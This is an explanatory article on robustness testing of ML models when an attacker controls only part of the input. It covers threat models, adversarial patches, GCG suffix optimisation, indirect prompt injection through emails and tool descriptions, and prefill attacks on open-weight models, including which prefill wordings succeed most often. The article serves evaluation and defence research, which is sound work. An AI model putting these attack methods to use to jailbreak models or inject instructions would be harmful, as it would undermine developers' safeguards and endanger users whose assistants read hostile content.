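# Robustness tests in which the attacker controls only part of the input

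## What a robustness claim says about the attacker

A robustness test measures how often a machine-learning model fails when someone chooses its input to make it fail. The tester plays the attacker, runs an attack on a set of test cases and reports the *attack success rate*, the share of cases in which the attack reaches its goal. A *region* is a part of the input that the attacker may change. An attacker with *restricted access* may change one or more regions and nothing else, while an attacker with *full access* may change the whole input, within any stated limit on the size of the change.

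The meaning of "attack success rate 1%", reported for a hypothetical assistant that reads and answers email, depends on which part of the input the attacker controlled. If the attacker wrote one email in the user's inbox, it means that one in a hundred hostile emails from strangers got the assistant to do something its user had not asked for. If the attacker controlled only the last 20 tokens of the user's prompt (a token is a word or a piece of one, the unit in which language models process text), the figure applies to users who type a forbidden request and add a short string at the end, but not to users who reword the request. If the attacker wrote the whole prompt, and so could reword the request freely, 1% would be a much stronger claim about users, but it still wouldn't cover hostile emails. A company deciding whether to give the assistant access to its staff's inboxes needs to know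 which of these tests produced the number.

### Adversarial examples, jailbreaks and injections

Adversarial examples come from research on image classifiers. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines one as an image that is close to an ordinary image under some measure of distance but that the classifier gets wrong. For example, changing every pixel in a photograph of a tabby cat by an amount too small to see can make the classifier label it a bowl of soup.

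A *jailbreak* is a user's attempt to make a model do something its developer has trained it to refuse. For example, a pupil whose AI homework tutor won't give finished answers might claim to be the teacher checking the answer key.

In *indirect prompt injection*, a third party attacks the user by planting instructions in material that a model reads while working for that user. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea in *Not what you've signed up for* and showed that text hidden from human readers on a web page could steer Microsoft's Bing Chat as it summarised the page. A harmless version would be a recipe site with a line in white letters telling any assistant to recommend one brand of olive oil.

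### The parts of a threat model

A *threat model* states what an attacker wants, knows, can change and can spend. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, divide it into goals, knowledge and capabilities, and argue that without one a proposed defence is often either unfalsifiable or trivially falsifiable. The taxonomy of NIST (2025), the US standards institute, likewise lists capabilities and knowledge separately. For an attacker who controls only part of the input, "capabilities" is still too coarse a heading. It runs together what the attacker can alter, what the attacker can see and how long the attacker can keep trying. Splitting it gives five parts:

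| Part | What it fixes | A stranger who emails the assistant's user | A user who attacks a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | The outcome that counts as success | The assistant forwards a private message | The chatbot complies with a request it should refuse |
| Knowledge | What the attacker knows of the model and its defences | Perhaps only the product's name | Anything from the product's name to the model's weights |
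| Write access | What the attacker can change in the input | The text of the email | The whole user turn, that is, the message the user types |
| Read access | What of the input the attacker can see when preparing the attack | The email, but not the user's request | The conversation, usually without the developer's instructions |
| Budget | The limit on size of change, tokens, queries or computation | As many emails as the spam filter lets through | As many attempts as the account allows |

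An attack success rate means little without the number of attempts allowed, because more attempts alone can turn a low rate into a high one. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from the security firm Gray Swan for Anthropic's model. Strong injections succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. Newer models do better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts for Claude Opus 5 on a Gray Swan test.

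The measured failure rate also depends on the choice of attacks. In November 2025 Anthropic published a rate of 1.4% for Opus 4.5 in its browser extension, with 100 attempts per test environment, counted over the attacks that the model encountered. It has since retired that test because the latest models scored zero on it. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports results on a newer set of attacks from professional red-teamers. Opus 4.5 with the best safeguards of November 2025 fails 16.7% of the time on this set, while Opus 5 with current safeguards does not fail at all. Anthropic describes the newer attacks as stronger, but does not say that the attacker controls a larger region of the input.

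Carlini and colleagues use "white-box" for an attacker with complete knowledge of the model and its parameters, and "black-box" for one without that knowledge, who may still be able to send queries. Neither term specifies which parts of the input the attacker can change, and "white-box" is the more likely to mislead because it sounds like total power. *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2020) tested white-box attacks that could alter only a square of 42 by 42 pixels, about 2% of the image. One of the defences it tested dampens areas where neighbouring pixel values change sharply. With the square kept the same size, the defended classifier was right on 78% of images when the attack ignored this step, but on only 14% when the attack took it into account.

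An *adaptive attack* is designed with knowledge of the defence it must beat. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar gap between fixed and adaptive attacks on language models. Against two prompt injection defences, a benchmark's fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1%, while an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against each.

An attacker with full knowledge of a model can even be allowed to control less of its input than an ordinary person can. *SoK* (2026), a review of jailbreak robustness, gives its white-box attackers the model's parameters, gradients and architecture, but rules out *prefill*, text placed at the start of the model's reply for the model to continue. Anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can use prefill. The reverse is just as common. For example, the black-box attackers in Nasr and colleagues'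 work can't see the model's internals but may send it any input they like.

### From small changes everywhere to a patch

Early work on adversarial examples mostly let the attacker change every pixel, but only slightly. The altered image *x′* had to satisfy *D*(*x*, *x′*) ≤ ε, where *D* measures the distance from the original *x* and ε is a small number. Under the most common choice of *D*, no pixel may change by more than ε. This limit is useful because a change that small should not alter what the picture shows, so a new label must be a mistake. Carlini and colleagues defend it as a well-defined problem on which researchers can make progress, but concede that it is "highly limited" and a poor match for real threats.

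Some researchers had already confined the attacker to a handful of pixels or to a pair of printed spectacles that fooled face recognition. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) generalized this restriction in *Adversarial Patch*. They removed the limit on how far a pixel may change and instead limited where the changes may go. An *adversarial patch* is a small image area that the attacker may fill with any pixel values. They used gradient descent to find the patch that maximizes the average log probability of a chosen wrong label over many images and random positions, sizes and rotations of the patch. In their demonstration, a standard classifier classified a table with a banana and a notebook on it as "banana" with 97% confidence. After they placed a printed sticker of the patch on the table, it classified the scene as "toaster" with 99% confidence.

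The maker of such a sticker doesn't need to see the scene where it will be used, so one person can design the patch and strangers can print it. But the patch has to be larger to work without that knowledge. Brown and colleagues point out that other researchers had fooled a classifier on most 32-by-32-pixel images by changing one pixel, about 0.1% of the picture. Those attackers knew both the model and the particular image, and they counted any wrong label as a success.

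Chiang and colleagues consider whole-image changes unrealistic for physical attacks, since a person with stickers or paint can alter an object but not the street behind it. A test that allows small changes everywhere therefore misrepresents a sticker attacker, who can change a smaller area but change it more. Good results on that test do not carry over to patches, and Brown and colleagues warned that defending against small changes alone was insufficient. Chiang and colleagues proposed the first defence against patches that comes with a *certificate*, a proof that no attack within a stated threat model changes the result on a given input. That threat model must also specify which region the attacker controls.

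### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

For language models, the most familiar attacker-controlled region is a string at the end of the prompt, called the *adversarial suffix*. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) largely made it familiar by introducing *Greedy Coordinate Gradient* (GCG), an attack that chooses the string token by token. The tester marks some positions in the prompt as changeable, fills them with placeholder tokens and sets a target, usually an opening phrase in which the model agrees to the request. The loss is the negative log of the probability that the model begins its reply with that target, so a lower loss means agreement is more likely. At each step, the algorithm uses the model's gradients to estimate which replacement tokens would lower the loss most, and shortlists 256 for each changeable position.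 Because gradients only roughly predict the effect of swapping one token for another, the algorithm then draws 512 candidate prompts at random from the shortlists, each with one token swapped, computes the true loss of each and keeps the best. Zou and colleagues ran 500 steps to optimize one 20-token string, which meant evaluating 256,000 candidate prompts.

The algorithm takes the changeable positions as an input, called the "modifiable subset", so they don't have to be at the end of the prompt. Zou and colleagues used two different regions. When they wanted the model to comply with a harmful request, they left the request unchanged and optimised a suffix. When they wanted it to print one exact string, the 20 optimised tokens made up the entire user prompt. They used a suffix in the first case because they wanted a universal attack, a single string that works after any request, which requires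 leaving the request itself fixed.

Later work kept the suffix format, even when its aim differed. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) describes GCG as the basis of many recent suffix attacks. An optimised string can also go before the rest of the prompt (a *prefix*) or inside it (an *infix*). Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) argue in *Beyond Suffixes* that tests which fix a single position overestimate robustness.

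### Who really has only a region

A jailbreaking user normally writes the whole user turn and can put anything in it, but can't change the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). When a jailbreak test allows changes only to a suffix, that limit comes from the attack algorithm and is not evidence about the people who will use the model. Zou and colleagues came close to demonstrating this. Some requests still failed against GPT-3.5 with the optimised suffix, and a suffix-only test would have counted all of these as successes for the model. One author then reworded the readable part of those prompts, with 30 seconds for each, and got nearly all of them through.

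A third party who plants text controls only part of the input. The sender of an email, for example, can write that email but cannot change the user's request, however clever the algorithm. In *RAISED* (2026), which trains agents to resist injected text, the adversary controls the output of one or more tools (programs that the model can call, such as a mail reader) and chooses where in that output a string goes. The adversary does not control the system prompt, the user's request or the model's parameters. For such an attacker the restriction is real, so a test that respects it is more faithful than one that gives the attacker control of everything.

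An attacker's role does not always determine which part of the input they control. Greshake and colleagues mention an exploit in which a website inserts a prompt into text that a visitor copies and pastes into a chatbot unread, so the third party's words arrive in the user turn. A user may also control very little of the input, as when a customer can fill in only one field of a web form.

### Mismatch in two directions

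*Threat-model mismatch* is a difference between the access a test gives the attacker and the access that real attackers have or that the robustness claim implies. A test that gives less access than real attackers have overstates robustness, because it leaves out attacks they can carry out. The standard example is a jailbreak test in which the attacker can only add a suffix to the prompt.

A test that gives the attacker more access than a real attacker would have can understate robustness. Suppose a tester studying hostile emails also lets the attacker rewrite the user's request. Many of the successful attacks may depend on that rewriting, which no sender of an email could do. The test doesn't always understate robustness, because attacks that change only the email would work for a real sender too. Carlini and colleagues apply the same principle to attempts to break a published defence. An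 attack outside the defence's stated threat model may be useful research, but it does not refute the defence's robustness claim.

Many mismatches are neither purely narrow nor purely wide, because the test covers one part of the input and the attacker controls another. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models with an identical injection, placed either in a tool's output or in its description, which the model reads before deciding what to call. Against Gemini-3-Flash, the injection succeeded 8.8% of the time in the output and 74.6% in the description. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 54.9% and 6.8%. If the real attacker publishes a tool and can write only its description, a test on outputs makes Gemini-3-Flash look far safer than it is and GPT-4.1 far more dangerous. Only a few models had large gaps, and the median success rate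 missed by testing outputs alone, compared with the higher of the two rates, was just 1.4 percentage points. But in 35 of the 78 possible pairs of models, which model was safer depended on where the injection was placed, so a buyer choosing between two models from a test on outputs could easily have picked the wrong one.

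## How restricted access and full access compare

A result for one attacker is guaranteed to carry over to another only if one of them can produce every input that the other can. An attacker with full access often can't produce every input that an attacker with restricted access can. For example, if an attacker may change the whole image but only slightly, that limit rules out most of the changes a person could make with a sticker. Comparing two attackers therefore starts with writing down exactly which inputs each can produce.

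### The allowed set

Call the original input *x* and the region *R*. The *content limit*, *B*, specifies what the attacker may put in the region, such as any pixel values from 0 to 1, or the original values changed by at most 0.05. The *allowed set*, *S*(*x*), contains every input *x′* that meets two conditions:

- *x′* is identical to *x* everywhere outside *R*;
- the content of *x′* inside *R* lies in *B*.

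For an adversarial patch, *R* is a small area and *B* permits any pixel values. For small changes everywhere, *R* is the whole image and *B* is tight. With full access and no limit, the allowed set contains every possible input.

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) writes a patched image as *r* ⊙ *x* + (1 − *r*) ⊙ *z*, where *x* is the original image, *z* is any image the attacker chooses, *r* is a grid of zeros and ones the size of the image, and ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The attacker's pixels replace the original ones only where *r* is zero.

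The *worst-case error* is the share of test cases for which the allowed set contains at least one input that makes the model fail. For a classifier *f* and test cases that pair an input *x* with its correct label *y*:

*E*(*S*) = average over (*x*, *y*) of [ max over *x′* in *S*(*x*) of 1{*f*(*x′*) ≠ *y*} ]

The term 1{…} equals 1 when the label is wrong and 0 when it is right. For a language model, it equals 1 when the attack succeeds and 0 when it fails. If the model's replies are partly random, the probability of success replaces the 0 or 1, and the arguments below still hold.

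The maximum is inside the average, so this attacker may choose a different *x′* for every test case, which requires seeing each input in advance. Someone who sends a hostile email can't see the user's request and must write one text that works for as many requests as possible. Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues (2025) make this point about prompt injection in *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users*, and therefore also test universal suffixes. The best single text can't do better than choosing the best text for each case, so the worst-case error is an upper limit on what the sender can achieve.

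### A larger set cannot lower the worst-case error

Suppose one attacker has the allowed set *S* and another has *T*, and *T*(*x*) contains all of *S*(*x*) for every test case. Then *E*(*S*) ≤ *E*(*T*), for this reason:

1. In each test case, any input in *S*(*x*) that breaks the model is also in *T*(*x*), so the maximum over *T*(*x*) is at least the maximum over *S*(*x*).
2. An average of numbers that are each at least as large is itself at least as large.

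The proof holds for any model, but only if both attackers have the same model, test cases and goal. The goal can easily change by accident. If the attacker can rewrite a forbidden request, the search can "succeed" by turning it into a harmless one, unless the tester still judges the reply against the original request.

An attack that succeeds within a smaller set of allowed changes also succeeds within any larger set that contains it. In the adaptive patch attacks of Chiang and colleagues, for example, the attacker could place the patch only in the corners of the image. An attacker who can place it anywhere can do at least as well. A proof of robustness against the larger set also holds for the smaller one. For example, a proof that covers every filling of a square also covers a triangle or a star that fits inside it, since the attacker may leave some of the square's pixels unchanged.

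### Unknown positions and varying lengths

Often the tester knows what an attacker can write but not where it will appear. The allowed set is then the union of the sets for all possible regions, and a test case counts as broken if the attack works in any region. An *n*-by-*n* patch fits into an *m*-by-*m* image in (*m* − *n* + 1)² positions, so a 5-by-5 patch has 784 possible positions even in a 32-by-32 image.

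In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) distinguish the error over a union of perturbation sets from the average of the errors over the separate sets. The union error is always at least as high, and they consider it the more natural measure for security, where the attacker picks whatever works best on each input. The average suits an attacker who can't control the position of the perturbation, such as someone who scatters stickers and hopes that a camera catches one.

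In text, the attacker usually adds words instead of overwriting existing ones, so the allowed set contains inputs of different lengths. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, define three such sets, in which the attacker adds at most *d* tokens to a prompt:

- *suffix*: one string at the end;
- *insertion*: one unbroken string at any position;
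- *infusion*: separate tokens scattered anywhere in the prompt.

Every suffix is also an insertion, and every insertion is also an infusion, so the worst-case error can rise but not fall from suffix to insertion to infusion. The number of possible arrangements, ignoring which tokens the attacker chooses, rises much faster. If a prompt has 50 tokens and the attacker may add up to 20, a suffix can have 20 different lengths. An insertion can also go in any of 51 places, counting both ends, which makes 1,020 arrangements. An infusion of exactly 20 tokens already has more than 10¹⁷. Kumar and colleagues knew of no existing attack that scattered its tokens, but included infusion to prepare for future ones.

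The inclusion also depends on defining the limit as "at most" a given number of tokens. The set of suffixes with up to 30 tokens contains every 20-token suffix, but the set with exactly 30 tokens contains none of them. GCG normally uses a fixed number of tokens, so a 20-token run and a 30-token run search sets that share no suffixes. The proof above does not apply in that case, and the worst-case error could in principle be lower for the 30-token set.

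### Patches and small changes everywhere

An attacker who can change a patch freely and an attacker who can change every pixel slightly can each produce images that the other can't. The patch attacker can put a black square on a light background, which changes some pixels far too much for the small-change attacker. The small-change attacker can darken the whole image very slightly, which alters pixels that the patch attacker can't touch. The only images both can produce are those with small changes confined to a patch.

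A made-up example shows how much the attacker's access can matter. Two classifiers, A and B, each take a 10-by-10 image, multiply every pixel value by a fixed weight, and add the results to a constant. The label is right as long as the total is above zero. A gives all 100 pixels a weight of 0.1. B gives four pixels in a 2-by-2 block a weight of 1 and ignores the rest. Every pixel in the test image is 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. The constant is −4.6 for A and −1.6 for B, so both classifiers have a margin of 0.4.

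All the relevant weights are positive, so the best attack is to darken pixels. Darkening a pixel lowers the total by its weight times the change in its value, and a pixel that starts at 0.5 can drop by at most 0.5.

| What the attacker may do | Largest loss for A | Largest loss for B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change every pixel by up to 0.05 | 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5 | 4 × 1 × 0.05 = 0.2 | A fails, B holds |
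| Fill one 2-by-2 patch anywhere | 4 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.2 | 4 × 1 × 0.5 = 2.0 | A holds, B fails |
| Change every pixel freely | 100 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 5.0 | 4 × 1 × 0.5 = 2.0 | Both fail |

A buyer would choose B from the small-change test alone, but A from the patch test alone. Both classifiers fail when the attacker can change every pixel freely, as they must, because that attacker can do anything either limited attacker can. This result is of little use to the buyer because, as Carlini and colleagues point out, an attacker with no limit can replace the picture with one from another class, so any classifier should fail. They use the unlimited attack to check that the attack code works.

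The same classifiers show why the choice of position matters. A 2-by-2 patch has 81 possible positions in the image, and nine of them overlap B's block if the block is not at the edge. Any overlap breaks B, because blackening one of B's pixels lowers its score by 0.5. A randomly placed patch therefore breaks B only 11% of the time, while an attacker who chooses the position always succeeds.

A test that allows a patch at any one position doesn't cover an attacker who can use several positions at once. Classifier A withstands one patch anywhere in the image, but three separate patches together lower its score by 0.6, which is more than its margin. Similarly, Tramèr and Boneh prove that for certain linear classifiers, an attacker who combines scaled-down versions of a small pixel change and a small rotation or shift does more damage than one who picks the more effective of the two for each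 image.

Tramèr and Boneh also prove that a task itself can force a trade-off between resisting tiny changes to every input feature and resisting one large change to a single feature. In their example, the label is +1 or −1. One feature usually equals the label, while each of many others is very weakly correlated with it. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is unaffected by tiny changes to every feature, but one large change will fool it. A classifier that adds up the weak features resists one large change, but fails when every feature shifts a little. For suitable limits on the two attacks, no classifier can have an average error across them below 50%, the error rate of always answering "+1". The trade-off is less extreme on real images, where neural networks that Tramèr and Boneh trained against several kinds of attack usually made 5 to 10 percentage points more errors than networks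 trained against the one kind being tested.

Other experiments found that robustness to one kind of attack carries over poorly to others. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) reports that training an image classifier against one kind of change can even make it weaker against another. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training language models against prefill attacks gave little protection against text inserted at random positions.

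Carlini and colleagues nevertheless think that a model which fails a test with small changes everywhere will "almost certainly" also fail against more realistic attackers. This follows from the inclusion proof if the realistic attacker can also make small changes to the whole image, but not if the attacker can only use a sticker, where A is a counterexample. However, A is a toy example, and their claim is a judgement about real networks, which may well have both weaknesses. They also say that comparing a defence built for small changes everywhere with one built for changes to a few pixels is "not meaningful".

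### Worst-case error and measured success

For A and B, a few multiplications give the exact worst case. For a large neural network, computing it is usually infeasible. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ different 20-token suffixes, and an attack tries only a tiny fraction of them. Finding a suffix that works proves that the test case is breakable, but a working suffix may still exist if the attack finds none. The measured attack success rate is therefore a lower bound on the worst-case error for the same test cases, provided that the tester counts only genuine successes. A classifier's measured accuracy under attack is similarly an upper bound on its worst-case accuracy.

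Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, call the gap between a model's true and measured robustness its "obscurity" to the attack used. They retested published image defences with a search that needs no gradients, under the same limit on pixel changes. One defence fell from 75% accuracy in its original test to 0%. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) found that nine defences that adjust the image or the model while it is running were all weaker than reported. New attacks reduced the accuracy of one from the reported 51% to 3.7%. The attackers in these retests had better search methods but no more write access than before.

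### Why more access can give a lower measured rate

*M*(*S*) is the success rate measured by a search over the set *S*. If *T* contains *S*, then *M*(*S*) ≤ *E*(*S*) ≤ *E*(*T*), and also *M*(*T*) ≤ *E*(*T*). These inequalities don't determine whether *M*(*S*) or *M*(*T*) is larger. A wider search has more successful inputs to find, but it can also miss them among the additional unsuccessful ones.

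GCG, for example, usually tests 512 swaps per step, however many positions the attacker can change. It shortlists 256 replacement tokens for each position. With 20 positions, that makes 5,120 possible swaps, and a step tests at most a tenth of them. With 200 positions, there are 51,200, and a step tests at most a hundredth. Unless the tester also increases the number of swaps tested per step or the number of steps, the search covers a smaller share of the shortlisted swaps with each added position.

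Longer strings can help an attacker if the search can use the extra tokens, but experiments have had mixed results. In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (2024), suffixes longer than about 25 tokens did worse in a 1,000-step random search, on both the search's objective and the success rate. But the success rate of *LARGO* (2025), an attack that uses a different search method, rose from 13% with 50 tokens to 65% with 300 on Llama 2-7B.

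*Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) used the harmless task of getting models to output the word "purple" after training them not to. The more heavily defended models required longer attack strings, more optimization steps and sometimes a hand-written starting string. One required a 300-token string and 2,300 steps. A test limited to GCG's usual 20 tokens and 500 steps might have made that model look robust.

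Longer strings can also do worse. Yang and colleagues optimised one universal suffix on 10 prompts and tried it on 198 others. It succeeded on 75.3% of them in the main experiment, but longer suffixes of 25 and 30 tokens succeeded on only 64.1% and 45.5%. Yang and colleagues suspect that the longer suffixes overfit, because extra tokens let the search exploit more details of the 10 training prompts that the other prompts don't share. If an attacker can't see the rest of the prompt, a suffix that scores better during the search may therefore work less well in the actual attack.

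A low measured success rate for an attacker who controls the whole input does not reliably show that an attacker who controls only part of it would also rarely succeed. If a search over whole prompts broke a chatbot in 2% of cases, suffix attacks could still succeed more often, because the search may have missed the suffixes that work.

If the measured attack success rate falls when the attacker is allowed a larger set of changes, the search is probably weak. Athalye and colleagues and Carlini and colleagues both treat such a drop as a warning sign, whether the attacker is allowed larger changes or given more knowledge of the model. An attacker who knows the model's weights can ignore them, and so can do everything an attacker without them can. If attacks that use the weights succeed less often than attacks that don't, the tester should suspect that the gradients are misleading the search.

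### Starting the wider search from the restricted solution

The tester can prevent the measured rate from falling by starting the wider search where the restricted one ended. This works whenever the wider set contains the restricted one:

1. Run the restricted attack and save the best input it finds for each test case.
2. Make the additional positions changeable, but begin with their existing content. For a suffix attack widened to the whole prompt, this means keeping the optimised suffix and the original wording of the request.
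3. Continue the search from there, saving the best input found at any point, since some searches move to a worse input along the way.
4. Count the test case as broken if any input from either search succeeds.

If the wider attacker can use every input available to the restricted one, the tester can start the wider attack with the restricted attack's successful inputs, so its measured success rate can't be lower. Two fixed suffix lengths don't overlap in this way, but the tester can still try the shorter suffix unchanged. If it succeeds, the success counts for an attacker who may use either length.

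A tester who has already run the two searches separately can recover part of what each missed by counting a prompt as broken if either search broke it. Suppose a suffix search breaks 30 of 100 prompts and a search over the whole prompt breaks 20, with 12 prompts in common. An attacker with full access can also use the suffixes and so breaks at least 38 prompts, which means reporting 20% for that attacker would be a mistake. Carlini and colleagues recommend this case-by-case method for combining any set of attacks under the same threat model.

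Yang and colleagues show that the starting point can greatly affect an attack's success. They tested SecAlign, a defence that trains a model to ignore instructions planted in data. Their method attacks a series of *checkpoints*, copies of the model saved during that training. It starts with an early copy that is still easy to attack, then uses each successful suffix as the starting point for the next copy. On a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, over 20 prompts with varied injected instructions, ordinary GCG succeeded 15% of the time and the checkpoint method 80%, with the same number of steps. Ordinary GCG found no universal suffix that worked on the held-out prompts, while the checkpoint method produced the suffix that worked on 75.3% of them.

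A good starting point also greatly reduced the computation needed. Yang and colleagues used the universal suffix that had worked on this model to start an attack on a related model with a newer version of the defence. After five more steps, the attack succeeded on 78.3% of held-out prompts. When they started from the suffix that ordinary GCG had produced on the first model, the attack still failed after 5,000 more steps. The attacker controlled a suffix in all of these comparisons, so they are evidence about starting points in general and do not test a move from a small region to a large one.

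A search that starts from the restricted solution may stay close to it and miss attacks that use the new access in a completely different way, such as rewording the request from scratch. The measured gain from wider access will then be too small. To reduce this risk, the tester can also run the wider search from several fresh starting points and count a success from any of them.

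## Finding which parts of the input an attacker can write

A tester can't write down the allowed set without knowing the region *R*, which depends on how the product assembles the model's input. In a chatbot, software combines the messages the user sees with the developer's instructions, formatting markers, documents, tool output and sometimes pictures, and gives the model the result as one long sequence. A tester who guesses *R* from what is on the screen can easily make it too small or too large.

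### Tracing the input

The tester can find the region in four steps:

1. **Record the exact input.** Log the tokens and images at the last point before the model processes them, after the software has filled in its templates, cut long documents short and resized pictures. If a provider adds text that the tester can't see, list it as unknown.
2. **Divide it by origin.** The usual parts are the system prompt, tool descriptions, the user turn, retrieved passages, tool results, images, the model's earlier replies and the start of its next reply. There are also *chat-template tokens*, the markers that show the model where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Keep dividing until anyone who can write some of a part can write all of it. A tool result that lists three emails has three senders, and within each email the sender writes the subject and body while the mail server writes the time of arrival.
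3. **Record the access to each part.** Note who can write it, who can read it and what prevents everyone else from doing so. The last entry should name a mechanism, such as a login or a check in the server's code. The absence of a button in the app is not a mechanism, because an attacker may be able to send requests to the server without the app.
4. **Repeat this for every call to the model.** An agent may call the model dozens of times during one task, and the later inputs contain earlier tool results and the model's own notes.

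Software or the model computes some parts of the input from other parts. For example, if the assistant summarises old emails to save space, a sender can influence the summary but not dictate it. The tester should record this as indirect write access, because a test that changes only the original email and stops after one call will miss it.

### An email assistant and three attackers

Suppose a company runs an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) as an email assistant on its own server. Employees type requests into a side panel, and the software looks up relevant passages in the staff handbook and fetches emails with a mail tool. The attacker could be an employee who wants the assistant to break its rules, an outsider who emails the company, or someone with no connection to the company who has downloaded the same model and runs it at home.

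| Part of the input | Employee | Outside sender | Person running their own copy | What protects the company's version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt and tool descriptions | No access | No access | Write, read | Only the developers can change files on the server |
| User turn | Write, read | No access | Write, read | The employee's login |
| Chat-template tokens | Read | Read | Write, read | The server converts any markers in typed or emailed text to ordinary characters |
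| Handbook passages | Read | No access | Write, read | Only the personnel department has editing rights |
| A new email, with its subject, body and images | Write, read | Write, read | Write, read | Nothing except a spam filter |
| Emails from other people | Read | No access | Write, read | The logins of the other mail accounts |
| Start of the model's reply | Read, once it appears | No access | Write, read | The server rejects requests that contain a partly written reply |

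The outside sender can write only one row of the table, the email. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026), which proposes a defence against indirect prompt injection, describes a similar attacker, who controls only content that reaches the model through tool results. The paper also lists what this attacker can't touch: the system prompt, the user turn, the tool descriptions, the text-generation settings and the servers. Such a list is useful because a reader can check each exclusion against a real product.

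The employee can write both the user turn and some of the emails, since employees can email themselves. A jailbreak test that changes only the user turn would miss an employee who puts half of a forbidden request in an email and asks the assistant to act on it.

The person at home controls every row, but only in their own copy of the model. They can get it to produce text that its developer wanted it to withhold, but they can't read the company's mail this way. Russinovich likewise points out that open weights alone give no access to an agent's tools, credentials or infrastructure. The outside sender may also download the model and use it to prepare a better email. This gives the sender more knowledge, but the email is still the only part of the input they can write.

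If a protection in the last column fails, the region the attacker can write changes. For example, if the server did not convert the markers, a sender could include the marker for a new user turn in an email, and the model might take the text after it for a request from the employee. The tester should therefore check that the protections work rather than just copy them from a design document.

The same tracing shows which text a defence covers. CounterSteer changes the model's internal activations at every token of every tool result, so the software has to mark where tool results begin and end. CounterSteer does not cover text outside those marks, such as a hostile email that an employee copies into the side panel, because that text arrives in the user turn.

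### Why prefill works

Testers often leave out the region in the last row of the table. A language model writes its reply one token at a time, and each token depends on the request *x* and the reply so far. Normally, the model draws its first token from *P*(*y*₁ | *x*). In a prefill attack, the attacker leaves the request unchanged but fixes the first *k* tokens of the reply, *ŷ*₁ to *ŷ*ₖ, and the model draws its next token from *P*(*y*ₖ₊₁ | *x*, *ŷ*₁, …, *ŷ*ₖ).

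After safety training, a model is often very likely to refuse at the start of its reply to a harmful request, but much less likely to refuse once the reply has begun by agreeing. As a made-up example, suppose a model begins by agreeing 1% of the time, refuses the rest of the time, and goes on to answer in 90% of the cases where it has agreed. A user who writes the agreement for the model then raises the chance of getting an answer from 0.9% to 90%.

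This also explains why prefill attacks take so little compute. GCG's long search only makes the model likely to begin its reply by agreeing, and an attacker who can write the start of the reply doesn't need that search.

### How well prefill works on open-weight models

Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) carried out the largest study of prefill attacks so far, *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*. They tested models from six providers, including Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Llama 3 and 4, GPT-OSS, Kimi-K2-Thinking and GLM-4.7. Their main test set has 179 plainly harmful requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They prepared five versions of each of 23 kinds of prefill, for a total of 115 attempts per request.

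Two other models judged the replies without seeing the prefill, and an attack counted as successful only if both judged the reply to be of substantial help. Struppek and colleagues also sent each request 115 times without a prefill, which is a good control because some models comply anyway with so many attempts. DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful reply to 83% of the requests without prefill, so the extra write access accounts for only a small part of its near-100% rate with prefill. The increase is much larger for Kimi-K2-Thinking and Qwen3-Next, which refused far more often without prefill.

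The study compares six large recent models in detail. The best single kind of prefill succeeded on more than 90% of requests for four of them, 74% for GLM-4.7, and about 32% for the reasoning version of Qwen3-Next. An attacker who could try all 23 kinds succeeded on nearly every request for most of the models, and on 75% for that version of Qwen3-Next. Larger models were generally no more robust than smaller ones in the same family.

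The success rate depended heavily on the wording of the prefill. A general phrase of agreement succeeded on 20% of requests on average, while an agreement that named the topic of the request succeeded on 47%. The most successful kind, which imitated internal system messages, reached 74%. A tester who tries only one stock phrase may therefore wrongly conclude that a model resists prefill.

The start of the reply can also be more than one region. Reasoning models write their thinking and then a final answer, with markers between the two. When Struppek and colleagues placed prefills at the start of the larger GPT-OSS model's thinking, all 23 kinds together succeeded on 25% of requests. When they left the thinking empty and placed the prefills in the final answer, they succeeded on at least 99%. Testing only the thinking would have made the model look fairly safe against an attacker who can write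 in both places.

For several other reasoning models, the harmful text appeared almost entirely in the thinking, and the final answer was often a refusal. Struppek and colleagues counted these cases as successes. That rule is right for someone who runs the model at home and can read everything it writes, but it would be too strict for a product that never shows users the thinking.

An attack can also damage the model's abilities. With its thinking left empty, GPT-OSS scored 10 to 54 percentage points lower on mathematics problems, depending on the kind of prefill. A prefill written for GPT-OSS, which imitated the model's own safety check, lowered its score by only about 5 points and succeeded on 92% of harmful requests. The study did not check whether the harmful answers were correct, and its requests needed little reasoning, so these success rates may not hold for difficult technical questions.

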